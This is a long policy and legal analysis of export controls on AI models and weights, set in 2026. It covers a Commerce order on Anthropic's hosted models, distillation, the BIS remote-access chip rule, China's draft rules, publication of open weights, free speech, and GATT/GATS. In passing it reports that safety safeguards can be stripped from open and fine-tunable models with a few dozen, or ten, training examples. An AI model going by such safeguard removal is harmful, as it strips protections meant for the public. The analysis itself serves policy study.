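The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services directly, under a statute that covers transactions as well as exports. Commerce might borrow that approach, but the EAR rest on a different statute. The sanctions statute also protects "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers, and has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

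#### Does distillation turn access into a transfer?

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. A company sends a large number of questions to the stronger model, collects the replies and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the questions are varied enough, the new model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the risk.

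A million answers of 4,096 tokens each come to about 16 gigabytes of text. At the price Moonshot AI charges for its Kimi K3, they would cost about $61,000, a small sum for a laboratory, but a customer who asked ten questions a day would need 274 years to collect them. Distillation is therefore a reason to restrict bulk use, or to require providers to look for it, but a poor reason to require a licence before an ordinary customer, such as a lawyer in Toronto, can ask one question.

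The copy is also a different item from Fable 5. It has its own weights, often a different architecture, and only part of Fable 5's ability, though it is still valuable to the laboratory.

The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work out much of a program's source code from its object code, though this is slow and difficult, but the EAR don't treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release of the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make giving someone access to it a release of the model itself.

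Commerce can answer that the EAR expressly excludes object code from the deemed-export rule but has no such exclusion for AI models. This helps only if using a model would otherwise be a release, which Commerce hasn't shown. The object code comparison also understates Anthropic's case, because a user of object code at least has the program, while a user of Fable 5 has only its output.

#### Could a single answer be technology?

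Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers may be technology even if the model itself isn't. An answer that explains how to build a controlled item may be "information necessary" for developing it. This avoids the question of whether anything is released, since the user plainly receives the answer.

The theory works well for particular answers. Take three that a user abroad might get:

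| The answer | Controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| A recipe for soup | No |
| A list of flaws in the user's own code, with fixes | Probably not; the control on intrusion software leaves out most work on reporting and repairing flaws |
| A working program that breaks into other people's computers, with an explanation of how to adapt it | Possibly |

Anthropic's account of the method that alarmed the government fits the middle row, while Sacks's is closer to the last row. The legal result under this theory could therefore depend on a technical fact that the two sides never publicly agreed on.

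But the theory doesn't fit the order as Lutnick wrote it. He required a licence for the two models, not for a class of answers, and he named no controlled items that the answers would help anyone make. To justify stopping all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that any user might obtain a dangerous answer. That argument relies on potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

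A licence requirement based on answers would also be hard for a provider to follow, because the provider would have to judge each answer before sending it, taking account of the user's country. Providers already filter some answers for safety, so this is possible, but the checks would resemble the safeguards whose reliability was disputed in June.

#### Why every country?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Japanese. One possible justification is that a Chinese military user could open an account by posing as a Canadian, but he could also pose as an American, and the order did not restrict Americans. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign military intelligence. It found no precedent for using that fear to require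 a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and bar Commerce from enforcing it. It argued that the order went beyond Commerce's powers under the statute, and that a model's answers are informational materials, which the government may not restrict in this way.

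Export controls are hard to challenge in court. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies, so a claimant can't simply argue that a decision was unreasonable. The most important claim is therefore that Commerce exceeded its powers, which depends directly on whether access to a model is an export.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case once the challenged order is withdrawn, unless the government could easily reissue it. Legion could argue that this exception applies because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, so the difference between the older opinions and the June letters remains unresolved.

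### The Remote Access Security Act

Months before the order, on 12 January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give Commerce power over remote use by adding "remote access" to the 2018 Act as a new kind of transaction, beside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from a different location than the item. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

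The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June, and the Senate is not known to have voted on it.

Supporters of the older position see the bill as good evidence that Commerce doesn't yet have this power, since otherwise Congress would have little need to grant it. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill this way. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims, and courts are cautious about drawing conclusions from bills that never became law. The cloud opinions are better evidence because in them the agency itself explained what its rules cover.

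If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to show that using a hosted model is a release, but the remote access would still have to be to an *item* under US jurisdiction. Chips and servers plainly are items, and they were a large part of the worry behind the bill. For a hosted model, Commerce would have to say whether the item was the model, its weights or something else.

The wording is also broader than the bill's title suggests. The user must be a foreign person and must be somewhere other than where the item is, but doesn't have to be abroad. A Canadian in Seattle who uses a model on a server in Oregon fits the definition.

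### The November 2026 rule on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since restricted one form of remote access without waiting for the Senate. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was announced on 15 November and took effect on 19 November. It covers foreign data centres that rent advanced American chips to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Chinese companies can't import these chips without a licence, but before the rule they could legally use them in a third country such as Malaysia.

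The rule requires a licence to ship the chips if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to such companies. It doesn't declare that renting out a chip is an export. Shipping a chip is an export by any definition, so BIS could avoid the argument it had needed in June. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing the cloud opinions without overturning them.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

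#### What the rule means for models

The rule does not require a licence for using a model. For example, no one needs a licence under the rule when a student in Shanghai asks an American chatbot a question, because the student isn't renting a data centre. The rule does affect Chinese developers who train or run their models abroad.

Training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations would take about 9,500 years on one chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second, and more than 12 years on 760 such chips. A Chinese company that wants to train a model of that size in Malaysia on American chips will therefore go far over the threshold, and the data centre will need a licence.

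Running a finished model takes less computing power than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. If those were H100s, a host could run eleven such clusters for Moonshot without exceeding the limit, but not twelve. A Chinese developer can still serve a modest number of foreign customers from Malaysia, but serving a very large number would require its host to get a licence.

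It is unclear whether the rule applies when an American developer sells answers from a data centre in Singapore to a large Chinese company that sends enough questions to keep a thousand chips busy. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which could describe this sale. The better reading may be that the customer is buying answers, not the use of chips, but the developer would want BIS's view first. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, but these are usually the Chinese company's own systems running on rented chips, so the exemption doesn't show how BIS would treat answers from someone else's model.

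Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold and the definition of linked data centres may change.

#### The end of the entry for weights

The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, which Commerce had refused to enforce but had never removed. Closed weights now have no entry of their own on the American list. A file of weights is still an item that an American developer can export, but the developer generally needs a licence only if another entry covers the file or if the destination, recipient or use is restricted.

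BIS has therefore moved its main control on foreign AI development back from weights to chips. On paper, the old rule required a licence for a Chinese company to bring home the weights of a closed model it had trained in Malaysia. The new rule instead requires a licence for the data centre where the company trains the model.

### China's line between access and installation

Under China's October 2026 draft, installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but using it through an app or API is not. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the distinction depends on whether restricted technology leaves China.

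This is very close to what BIS told American cloud companies from 2009. In both cases, the test is whether the customer, or anyone abroad, obtains the technology. The test in Lutnick's June order was whether a foreigner could benefit from it.

The two approaches differ most for models that are dangerous to use. The Chinese draft would restrict AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities, the kind of ability that prompted the June order. A Chinese developer would need an export licence to send such a model to a customer abroad but, under the spokesperson's test, would not need one to let the same customer use it over the internet. A control based on where the technology is located does not cover harm that a user can do remotely.

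The Chinese test also doesn't restrict distillation. A foreign laboratory could collect millions of answers from a restricted Chinese model without the developer exporting anything. The ministry may not mind, since many Chinese developers publish their weights and want foreign customers. The test is much easier to apply, because a developer knows where its servers are but often doesn't know its users' nationality.

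### The four cases under both systems

The table assumes a closed model with no entry on the American list, sold to a customer in Brazil. The Chinese column assumes a model that the draft would restrict.

| Test case | United States, ordinary rules | United States, under an order like that of 12 June | China, October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shipped on a drive | Export; usually no licence | Licence | Licence |
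| Weights downloaded across a border | Export; usually no licence | Licence | Licence |
| A question sent to a model hosted in the developer's country | No export | Licence | No export |
| Weights installed in a data centre in Brazil | Installation is an export, usually without a licence; customers' questions are not exports | Licence to install the weights, and to let foreign customers use them | Licence to install, probably automatic on the developer's own cloud; none for questions |

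The June order went much further, as the São Paulo data centre example shows. Under the ordinary American rules and the Chinese draft, the developer deals with the export authorities once, when it sends the weights, and can then serve every bank in Brazil. Under an order like Lutnick's, the developer may not give Brazilian customers access because they are foreign persons, even though the weights are already in Brazil and don't move when a customer uses the model.

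American and Chinese rules also treat a foreign engineer in the developer's own office differently. If a Brazilian engineer works with controlled weights in San Francisco and the weights count as technology, the developer needs a licence under the ordinary American rules. If she works with restricted weights in Hangzhou, the spokesperson's test doesn't apply until she takes a copy home, because nothing has left China before then.

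## Weights that anyone may download

A developer that posts its weights on a public site makes them available to every country at once. Export licensing is poorly suited to this, because a licence normally names a recipient and anyone can download from a public site. Most export control systems therefore do not control public information, but they are less clear about when private information becomes public.

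### What counts as published

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* sets out the American exclusion. Unclassified technology or software is "published", and no longer subject to the EAR, once it "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include library collections, open conferences and posting on a public website.

A published file is outside the EAR, so BIS cannot use an is-informed letter to require a licence for it. An unpublished file is still subject to the EAR even if it is not on the control list, so BIS can require a licence because of who might use it, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. The exclusion for published files covers only technology and software. If Commerce ever decided that a model was neither, the model would be a commodity, and publishing it would not exclude it from the regulations.

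WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that whether freely downloadable weights count as published depends on the model's licence. Copyright alone doesn't count as a restriction, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). K3 probably counts as published, because anyone may copy it and pass it on, and its special terms for large hosts restrict a line of business rather than distribution of the files. A developer that vets each applicant and forbids sharing has not published its weights, even if it approves thousands of people.

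BIS still controls two kinds of files after they are published. One is some encryption software, unless its source code meets certain conditions. The other is files posted online that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS could therefore write a similar rule for published weights, but it has not.

### Whether the exclusions protect the first upload

Earlier American guidance suggests that the first person to publish does not need a licence, although the words "has been made available" could be read to protect only later copies. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) covered exports of technology that "has been or will be published". The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covered a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Publishing was not subject to the EAR, although doing so without clearance might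 break other laws.

When BIS revised its definition of "published" in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole". Another pointed out that the proposed wording would let people remove controls on technology by publishing it. BIS confirmed in reply that published technology is not subject to the EAR. The State Department, which controls arms exports, had proposed that information released without official authorisation would not count as public. Thirty commenters objected to that proposal in their letters to BIS, whose own definition has no such condition.

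The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, which the EU and the UK largely copy, exempt technology and software "in the public domain". BIS described its own wording as substantially the same as Wassenaar's, but the Dutch government has read the exemption more narrowly than BIS. In 2012 it required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published a paper on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether the licence was required. On the Dutch government's reading, a European developer would need a licence before uploading weights that matched a control list entry. Few weights do, so this matters mainly for models fine-tuned for hacking or trained on controlled designs.

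ECCN 4E091, the entry for advanced closed weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed in November 2026, used the definition in section 734.7 and so did not restrict the first upload. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that BIS knew of no open model trained on more than 10^26 operations and judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Its examples of benefits included safety research by small groups, translation apps that small firms had built on open models, and governments' ability to test models themselves. The words "for now" show that BIS was making a policy choice and did not think the law prevented it from controlling open weights.

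China's October 2026 draft exempts technology that is already public, such as K3, but the exemption doesn't appear to cover new releases. Under the commerce ministry's test, a restricted model leaves China when its developer uploads it to an American site. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with the ministry before publishing their models in October, which suggests they did not regard publication as exempt.

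| Rule | Weights already public | First upload |
|---|---|---|
| EAR section 734.7 | Outside the regulations | Very probably outside |
| Wassenaar notes, as copied by the EU and the UK | Outside the controls | Disputed |
| 4E091, until November 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's October draft | Exempt | Licence, if the model is restricted |

It is hard to predict how strictly China would apply a licence requirement. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reasons that officials could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and so must have found the risks acceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches domestic networks closely. He wrote in August, before the draft, but a licence requirement would let officials act on fear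 of such attacks one model at a time.

### An upload from start to finish

Suppose a developer in Seattle trains a closed model using 3 × 10^26 operations and then decides to give it away. The files are about the size of K3's.

**Before the upload**, the weights are subject to the EAR like any other private file. Sending a copy to a company in Brazil for testing is an export. Under 4E091 that export needed a licence, which BIS would have presumed to refuse, but since November it has usually needed none. A plan to publish the weights later makes little difference. Section 734.7 covers material sent to journal editors or to researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention of making it public if it is accepted, but a commercial customer is neither an editor nor such a researcher.

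The server's location matters while the weights are being uploaded. The developer first copies the files to a private page, which takes several hours, and then opens the page to everyone. If the server is in Oregon, the weights stay in the United States until they are public, so the first foreign download is of a published file. If the server is in Frankfurt, the developer exports the weights before they are published. The old guidance on technology that "will be published" suggests that officials would not object, but a cautious developer would use the American server.

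To stop the release, BIS could send the developer an is-informed letter the day before, requiring a licence for any export of the weights. The developer could reply that it will export nothing, since the files will be outside the EAR by the time a foreigner can download them. BIS would answer that posting a file for the whole world is a transmission abroad, and that nobody should escape a licence requirement by breaking it on a large enough scale. BIS's answer makes practical sense, but the regulation favours the developer, because it has express exceptions that keep published encryption and gun files under the EAR and none for weights. No court is known to have decided the point. A developer facing criminal penalties would probably delay the release, so the letter might work even if it was unlawful. BIS could remove the doubt by adding weights to the exceptions.

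**After the upload**, the developer can delete the page but not the copies. The EAR may still apply to some of what people do with them:

- A company that fine-tunes the weights and keeps the result private has a new unpublished file. 4E091 allowed extra training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the computing needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the allowance was 7.5 × 10^25.
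- Some answers may be controlled technology, as with a hosted model. An analysis in Just Security gives the example of a missile guidance design, and a user in Seattle who generates one and emails it abroad may be exporting it.
- Americans still may not help certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence agencies, even with public files.

If a thief posts a closed model's weights, those weights also count as published under the literal wording of the EAR. When a commenter raised this in 2016, BIS agreed that its definition doesn't address posting by someone other than the rightful owner, and added that other laws do. Prosecutors can charge the thief, but the EAR may no longer restrict someone in Peru who downloads the file.

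### A copy given away under WTO law

A free download has no price and no obvious sale that customs officers could use to value it. They can use substitutes, such as the price of identical goods or the producer's costs, but neither helps much with K3, because every identical copy is free and an extra copy costs Moonshot almost nothing. If a traveller brings K3 into a country on a $100 drive, the weights add nothing to the drive's value.

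GATT's main obligations don't depend on a sale. Article XI applies to restrictions on importing any product, and national treatment covers rules on distribution and use as well as sale. If downloaded weights are goods, a government therefore needs the same justification for banning free weights as for banning paid ones.

A rival that can't compete with a free product might ask its government for an anti-dumping duty, which GATT allows when a company exports goods below their normal value and injures a domestic industry. K3 is free in China too, so comparing its export price with its home price shows no dumping. Investigators can sometimes use production costs instead, but they would have to spread the cost of training over an unknown number of downloads. GATS has no equivalent duty for services.

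The lack of a price doesn't by itself put a download outside GATS, as free chatbots show. It is harder to identify a service, since Moonshot usually does nothing for people after they download K3. Moonshot may still have a commercial motive for releasing the weights. Webster suggests, for example, that people who use Alibaba's free Qwen models might buy more from Chinese cloud companies. That is evidence of a commercial strategy, but the service those customers buy is cloud computing, not the download.

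Other companies in the chain are easier to classify. A firm that runs K3 for paying customers supplies a service, regardless of who made the weights. Hugging Face, the American company that stores and delivers the files, also supplies a service. A government that blocked Hugging Face to keep K3 out would be restricting an American service supplier, and the United States could complain if that government had opened the relevant sector. China would have a much weaker case over Moonshot's free weights unless a WTO panel accepted that downloads are goods.

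### Whether governments should restrict publication

Publication is hard to reverse, which is the main reason to restrict it. When Commerce objected to two hosted models in June, Anthropic switched them off the same evening. Moonshot could not do that with K3, because its weights are public. Safeguards built into the weights don't solve the problem, because users can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that this takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. If a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, the last good opportunity to prevent that is before its weights are published.

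*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates include the transfer of private weights before release and hardware. A model the size of K3 needs a cluster of specialised chips to run at full scale, so a government that controls chips keeps some influence over who can run it widely. Chip controls have much less effect on small models that run on a laptop.

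Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether a government could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own digital systems. A government could apply a ban at four points, none of them watertight:

| Who must comply | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The developer | Foreign developers can keep publishing |
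| The site that stores the files | Users can share copies elsewhere |
| The person who downloads them | Officials rarely see the download |
| The person who uses them | Officials can inspect a bank, but hardly a student at home |

The June order offers some evidence of the first problem. According to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. The timing doesn't prove that any customers switched because of the order, but the order couldn't stop the release. Sovereignty is another argument against a ban. A country may adopt open weights because no foreign government can switch them off, and a ban by the countries where developers are based would remove that option for future models.

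#### Are weights speech?

In the United States, requiring a licence to publish raises a constitutional problem because the First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required him to get an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held, two to one, that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the case never produced a settled precedent.

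The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over publishing and using open models. Source code can be speech even though a computer runs it, and posting weights lets other people study how a model works. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, adds that it should matter in court that the technology is a large *language* model.

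Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues, without relying on this distinction, that a limit on sending dangerous weights targets what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. This seems the better argument for a narrow rule about dangerous abilities. It would not justify a general rule against open weights, still less one that also stopped researchers from publishing papers about a model.

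In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free speech protections into any licence scheme regardless. Under the Supreme Court's 1965 rules for film censors, for example, the censor has to prove its case, decide quickly and get a prompt ruling from a judge. For weights, a statute might name the abilities that matter, require the developer to submit test results, and give the agency 30 days to go to court or let the release proceed. A month's delay is a small burden on the developer, given that a mistaken release is permanent.

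Recent American practice differs greatly from this. The June order came with a 90-minute deadline. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the Trump administration's newer framework for AI models a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework and outsiders don't know which models it covers, so a developer that wants to release open weights can't check whether it needs permission.

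#### Access and scrutiny

Defenders of open weights argue that restricting them would do more harm than supporters of restrictions admit. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter that presented open models as a way to increase competition and give people more control over the technology they rely on. Gomes applies the argument to poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it on ordinary servers. Without that option they would depend on foreign providers, or use models through informal channels that nobody monitors.

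Gomes's evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight comes largely from chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Weights are much easier to smuggle than chips, so the problem is, if anything, worse for weights. But chip smuggling offers little evidence about whether a ban would lead developers to release fewer dangerous models.

Gomes also notes that safeguards can be removed from closed models, a weakness that critics attribute to open ones. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect fine-tuning requests and cut off a customer, while nobody can do either for a copy on a private machine. Outside scrutiny is a better argument for openness. Anyone can test published weights for as long as they like without the developer's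 permission, so a government that distrusts a foreign developer doesn't have to rely on its claims.

Many people in this dispute want something between a ban on open models and complete freedom to release them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but proposes putting open models through the same risk review as closed ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by SiliconANGLE, describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and says that Anthropic has never called for a ban. Both positions depend on accurate tests of a model's abilities before its weights are uploaded, because the files can't be recalled afterward.

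## What each class lets a government restrict

A government may want to stop its developers' models from leaving the country or to keep foreign models out. GATT limits both kinds of restriction. GATS mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to sell in a country's market, and few of its rules help foreign customers when the supplier's government cuts them off.

### Export bans on goods

Article XI:1 of GATT forbids members from banning or restricting the export of "any product", whether through quotas, export licences or "other measures". The rule does not cover duties or taxes, so a government may tax exports of weights unless it has promised not to, as China did for most products when it joined the WTO.

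A dispute about computer chips shows how broadly the article applies. In 1986 Japan agreed with the United States to keep Japanese chipmakers from selling below cost in other countries. Japan's trade ministry asked the companies to comply, monitored their costs and export prices, and used demand forecasts to press them to produce less. Companies that failed to report their export prices risked prison or a fine, but no law forbade exporting below cost. When the European Economic Community complained, Japan replied that its requests were not binding and that companies were limiting exports in their own interest.

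In *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), a GATT panel rejected that defence. Article XI:1 refers to "measures", not laws, so the panel asked whether companies had enough incentive to comply and whether the restriction depended essentially on government action. It found that both were true, but accepted that not every official request counts as a measure. If weights are goods, the same reasoning could apply when officials phone a developer and ask it not to license its weights to a Brazilian bank, provided the developer has good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

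The panel also found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were a restriction. It contrasted them with an earlier case about imports, in which a licence issued on the fifth working day counted as automatic. By that standard, if weights are goods, a licence under China's October 2026 draft would probably be lawful without any justification if the commerce ministry grants it automatically within a week, as it might for a developer's own cloud abroad. A licence that officials can refuse, or can delay for about three months, would need a justification.

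*China – Raw Materials* concerned Chinese limits on exports of minerals such as bauxite and zinc. In 2012 the Appellate Body explained that Article XI covers prohibitions and restrictions that limit the quantity exported. China argued that it was conserving scarce resources and preventing a critical shortage, and lost on both points. Neither argument would help a government that restricts weights, since copying a model doesn't use it up. But many export bans survive because nobody challenges them. An article on the dispute, *China–Raw Materials*, counted at least 33 countries that banned some form of log or timber export in 2012.

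#### Whether security licences count

No tribunal has decided whether Article XI covers export licences that a government requires for security reasons. The European complaint about Japan's chips did not cover Japan's licensing under COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the legality of the American chip controls "a surprisingly close call".

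The United States could argue that "export licences" in Article XI means licences that share out a quota. A later dispute over China's rare earths gives this reading some support. The complaining governments challenged China's quotas under Article XI, but relied on a different commitment to challenge its rules on which companies could export.

The evidence for the broader reading is stronger. Article XI lists quotas and licences separately, which would be odd if licences mattered only as a way of running quotas. A 1999 panel on Indian import controls held that a licence which officials may refuse is by its nature a restriction. In 2012 WTO members agreed to report all their quantitative restrictions, including licences that are not automatic, and to give a legal justification for each. The WTO's guide names the security exception as one possible justification, and METI, Japan's trade ministry,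 includes it in its list of exceptions to Article XI. A government would need that exception only if the measure otherwise broke the rule.

Jaffe finds a possible argument for the United States in the panel report on *China – Raw Materials*. The panel reasoned that a licence is lawful if it only carries out a restriction that another WTO rule permits, as long as officials don't have undefined discretion to refuse it. But the WTO Appellate Body declared the panel's findings on export licensing moot because the request that opened the case had not set out those claims properly. The panel's reasoning therefore has no legal force, though a later panel may find it persuasive.

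The rules on goods also limit discrimination between destinations. Article I of GATT extends most-favoured-nation treatment to products "originating in or destined for" other countries, and it covers export formalities. The American entry for weights, 4E091, exempted recipients from 18 partner countries and presumed refusal for many others. If weights are goods, the United States would have had to justify that difference in treatment.

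### Export limits on services

GATS applies to measures "affecting trade in services", whether the supplier's government or the customer's government imposes them. A ban on selling hosted access abroad therefore falls within the agreement. It is harder to identify an obligation that the ban breaches, because most-favoured-nation treatment (Article II), market access (Article XVI) and national treatment (Article XVII) all protect "services and service suppliers of any other Member", not those of the Member imposing the ban.

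When Commerce cut off foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted a service that an American company supplied from the United States. None of the three articles gives a customer's government a right to have the service supplied. France could complain if the United States kept out French models, but it would struggle to complain that the United States stopped an American company from serving users in Lyon.

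Restrictions on inputs are even safer legally. Article XVI forbids quotas on the output of services in an opened sector, but a footnote exempts measures that "limit inputs for the supply of services". Suppose a country caps the number of AI chips each data centre may use, and a foreign-owned host there can no longer serve its customers abroad. The cap reduces the host's exports, but it limits chips directly and answers only indirectly, so the quota rule doesn't apply.

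#### The most-favoured-nation objection

The US Commerce Department often lets companies sell to one country but not another, which looks like the discrimination that Article II of the GATS forbids. Article II applies whether or not a country has opened the sector, so a complaining government wouldn't need to find a commitment in the American schedule.

The wording of the two treaties counts against this objection. Article I of GATT mentions products "destined for" other countries, but Article II of GATS has no such phrase. The negotiators of GATS knew the older text well, so they probably left the phrase out deliberately. Von Spankeren also notes that GATS gives special protection to the service supplier, while GATT protects the product. An American model is still an American service when a Chinese or Indian customer buys it.

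The objection is stronger when the buyer is also a supplier. Suppose a Chinese company and an Indian company each build a customer-service product on an American model and sell it to American shops. If Washington cuts off only the Chinese company, it disadvantages one foreign supplier relative to another. The GATS definitions help China's claim because they include measures on the purchase or use of a service. China would still have to show harm to the company's own services trade. In *Canada – Autos* (2000), the Appellate Body faulted a panel for assuming that a measure affected wholesalers as service suppliers without examining the evidence.

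The argument is weaker if the Chinese company sells only in China, because the American measure then affects no trade in the company's own service. It fails for an ordinary subscriber who supplies no service.

Treating hosts differently according to who owns them can also give rise to a claim under Article II. A Canadian company that hosts models through a subsidiary in Virginia is a Canadian supplier under mode 3 (commercial presence). If the United States let Japanese-owned hosts in Virginia serve Brazil but required the Canadian-owned host to apply for a licence, Canada would have a most-favoured-nation claim. It would have no such claim against an order that bound every host in the country equally.

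Some agreements outside the WTO fill part of the gap. The CPTPP and the USMCA both protect cross-border electronic transfers of information, outgoing as well as incoming, when a company from a member country makes them for its business. A Canadian company that used Fable 5 in its work could have argued that the June order restricted such transfers, whether Fable 5 was a good or a service. The United States would have answered with the USMCA's broad security exception.

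#### What follows for the four test cases

| Test case | WTO limits on an export ban by the developer's government |
|---|---|
| Weights shipped on a drive | GATT Article XI applies at least to the drive, so the government needs an exception |
| Weights downloaded across a border | The same, if a panel accepts that downloads are goods; otherwise almost none |
| A question sent to a model hosted abroad | Almost none |
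| Weights installed in a foreign data centre | As for a drive or a download when the weights leave; almost none on later sales to local customers |

A government that controls exports is therefore better off if weights are classed as services, because a complaint against its controls usually fails before the exceptions become relevant. If weights are goods, the complaining country has to show that a licence requirement exists, and the controlling government then has to prove that an exception covers it.

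A government that argues for the services label to protect its export controls gives up GATT's general ban on import restrictions. That ban would otherwise protect its developers' downloads in countries that never opened their computer services markets. The United States exports more closed models than any other country and also restricts them more, so it has reasons to want both the goods and the services label.

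### China's complaint about American chip controls

The nearest thing to a test case is DS615, a dispute that China began on 12 December 2022 by requesting consultations, the talks that must come before a panel. It followed American rules of October 2022 on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers. China's request covers "related services and technologies" as well as products. The provisions it invoked appear in the WTO's *Solicitud de celebración de consultas presentada por China* (2022), the Spanish text of the request:

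| Provision | China's claim |
|---|---|
| GATT Article I:1 | Products bound for China face worse export formalities than like products bound for other members |
| GATT Article XI:1 | American export licences restrict sales to China |
| GATT Article X:1 and X:3 | The United States imposed requirements on some companies before publishing them, and administers its rules unevenly |
| Article 2 of the agreement on trade-related investment measures | The controls are investment measures that breach GATT Article XI |
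| Article 28 of the intellectual property agreement | Patent owners can't freely transfer or license their patents |
| GATS Article VI | The United States doesn't administer its restrictions on services reasonably and impartially, or offer prompt review |

The US rules that China challenged forbid Americans to ship or service certain items for advanced chip factories in China without a licence, even when US export law doesn't cover the items themselves. This restricts service exports, such as an American engineer's repair of a Dutch machine in Shanghai. China's only claim under GATS was under Article VI, which concerns how a government administers its rules. It did not claim a breach of most-favoured-nation treatment, market access or national treatment. That fits the view that those three obligations don't cover a country's own service exports, although China reserved the right to add claims.

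Even the Article VI claim is awkward. The duty to administer measures reasonably applies only in sectors that the United States has opened. The right to prompt review belongs to the affected service supplier, who in the example is the engineer from Oregon, not the factory in Shanghai.

The request also challenges licence requirements for software and technology, but its main claims under GATT concern "products", and it does not explain whether software sent by cable is a product. A panel might have to decide this for the first time, and its answer would matter for weights. The panel could avoid the question by ruling only on the chips and machines, which are plainly goods.

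The Article X claim concerns letters that impose licence requirements on individual companies, a tool that Commerce later used against Anthropic. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed a licence requirement on some of its chips with immediate effect, weeks before BIS published the general rule. China said that traders could not learn of such requirements in time. Article X covers only measures "of general application", so a letter to a single company may fall outside it. The claim is stronger if officials send similar letters to several companies and then publish the same requirement as a rule.

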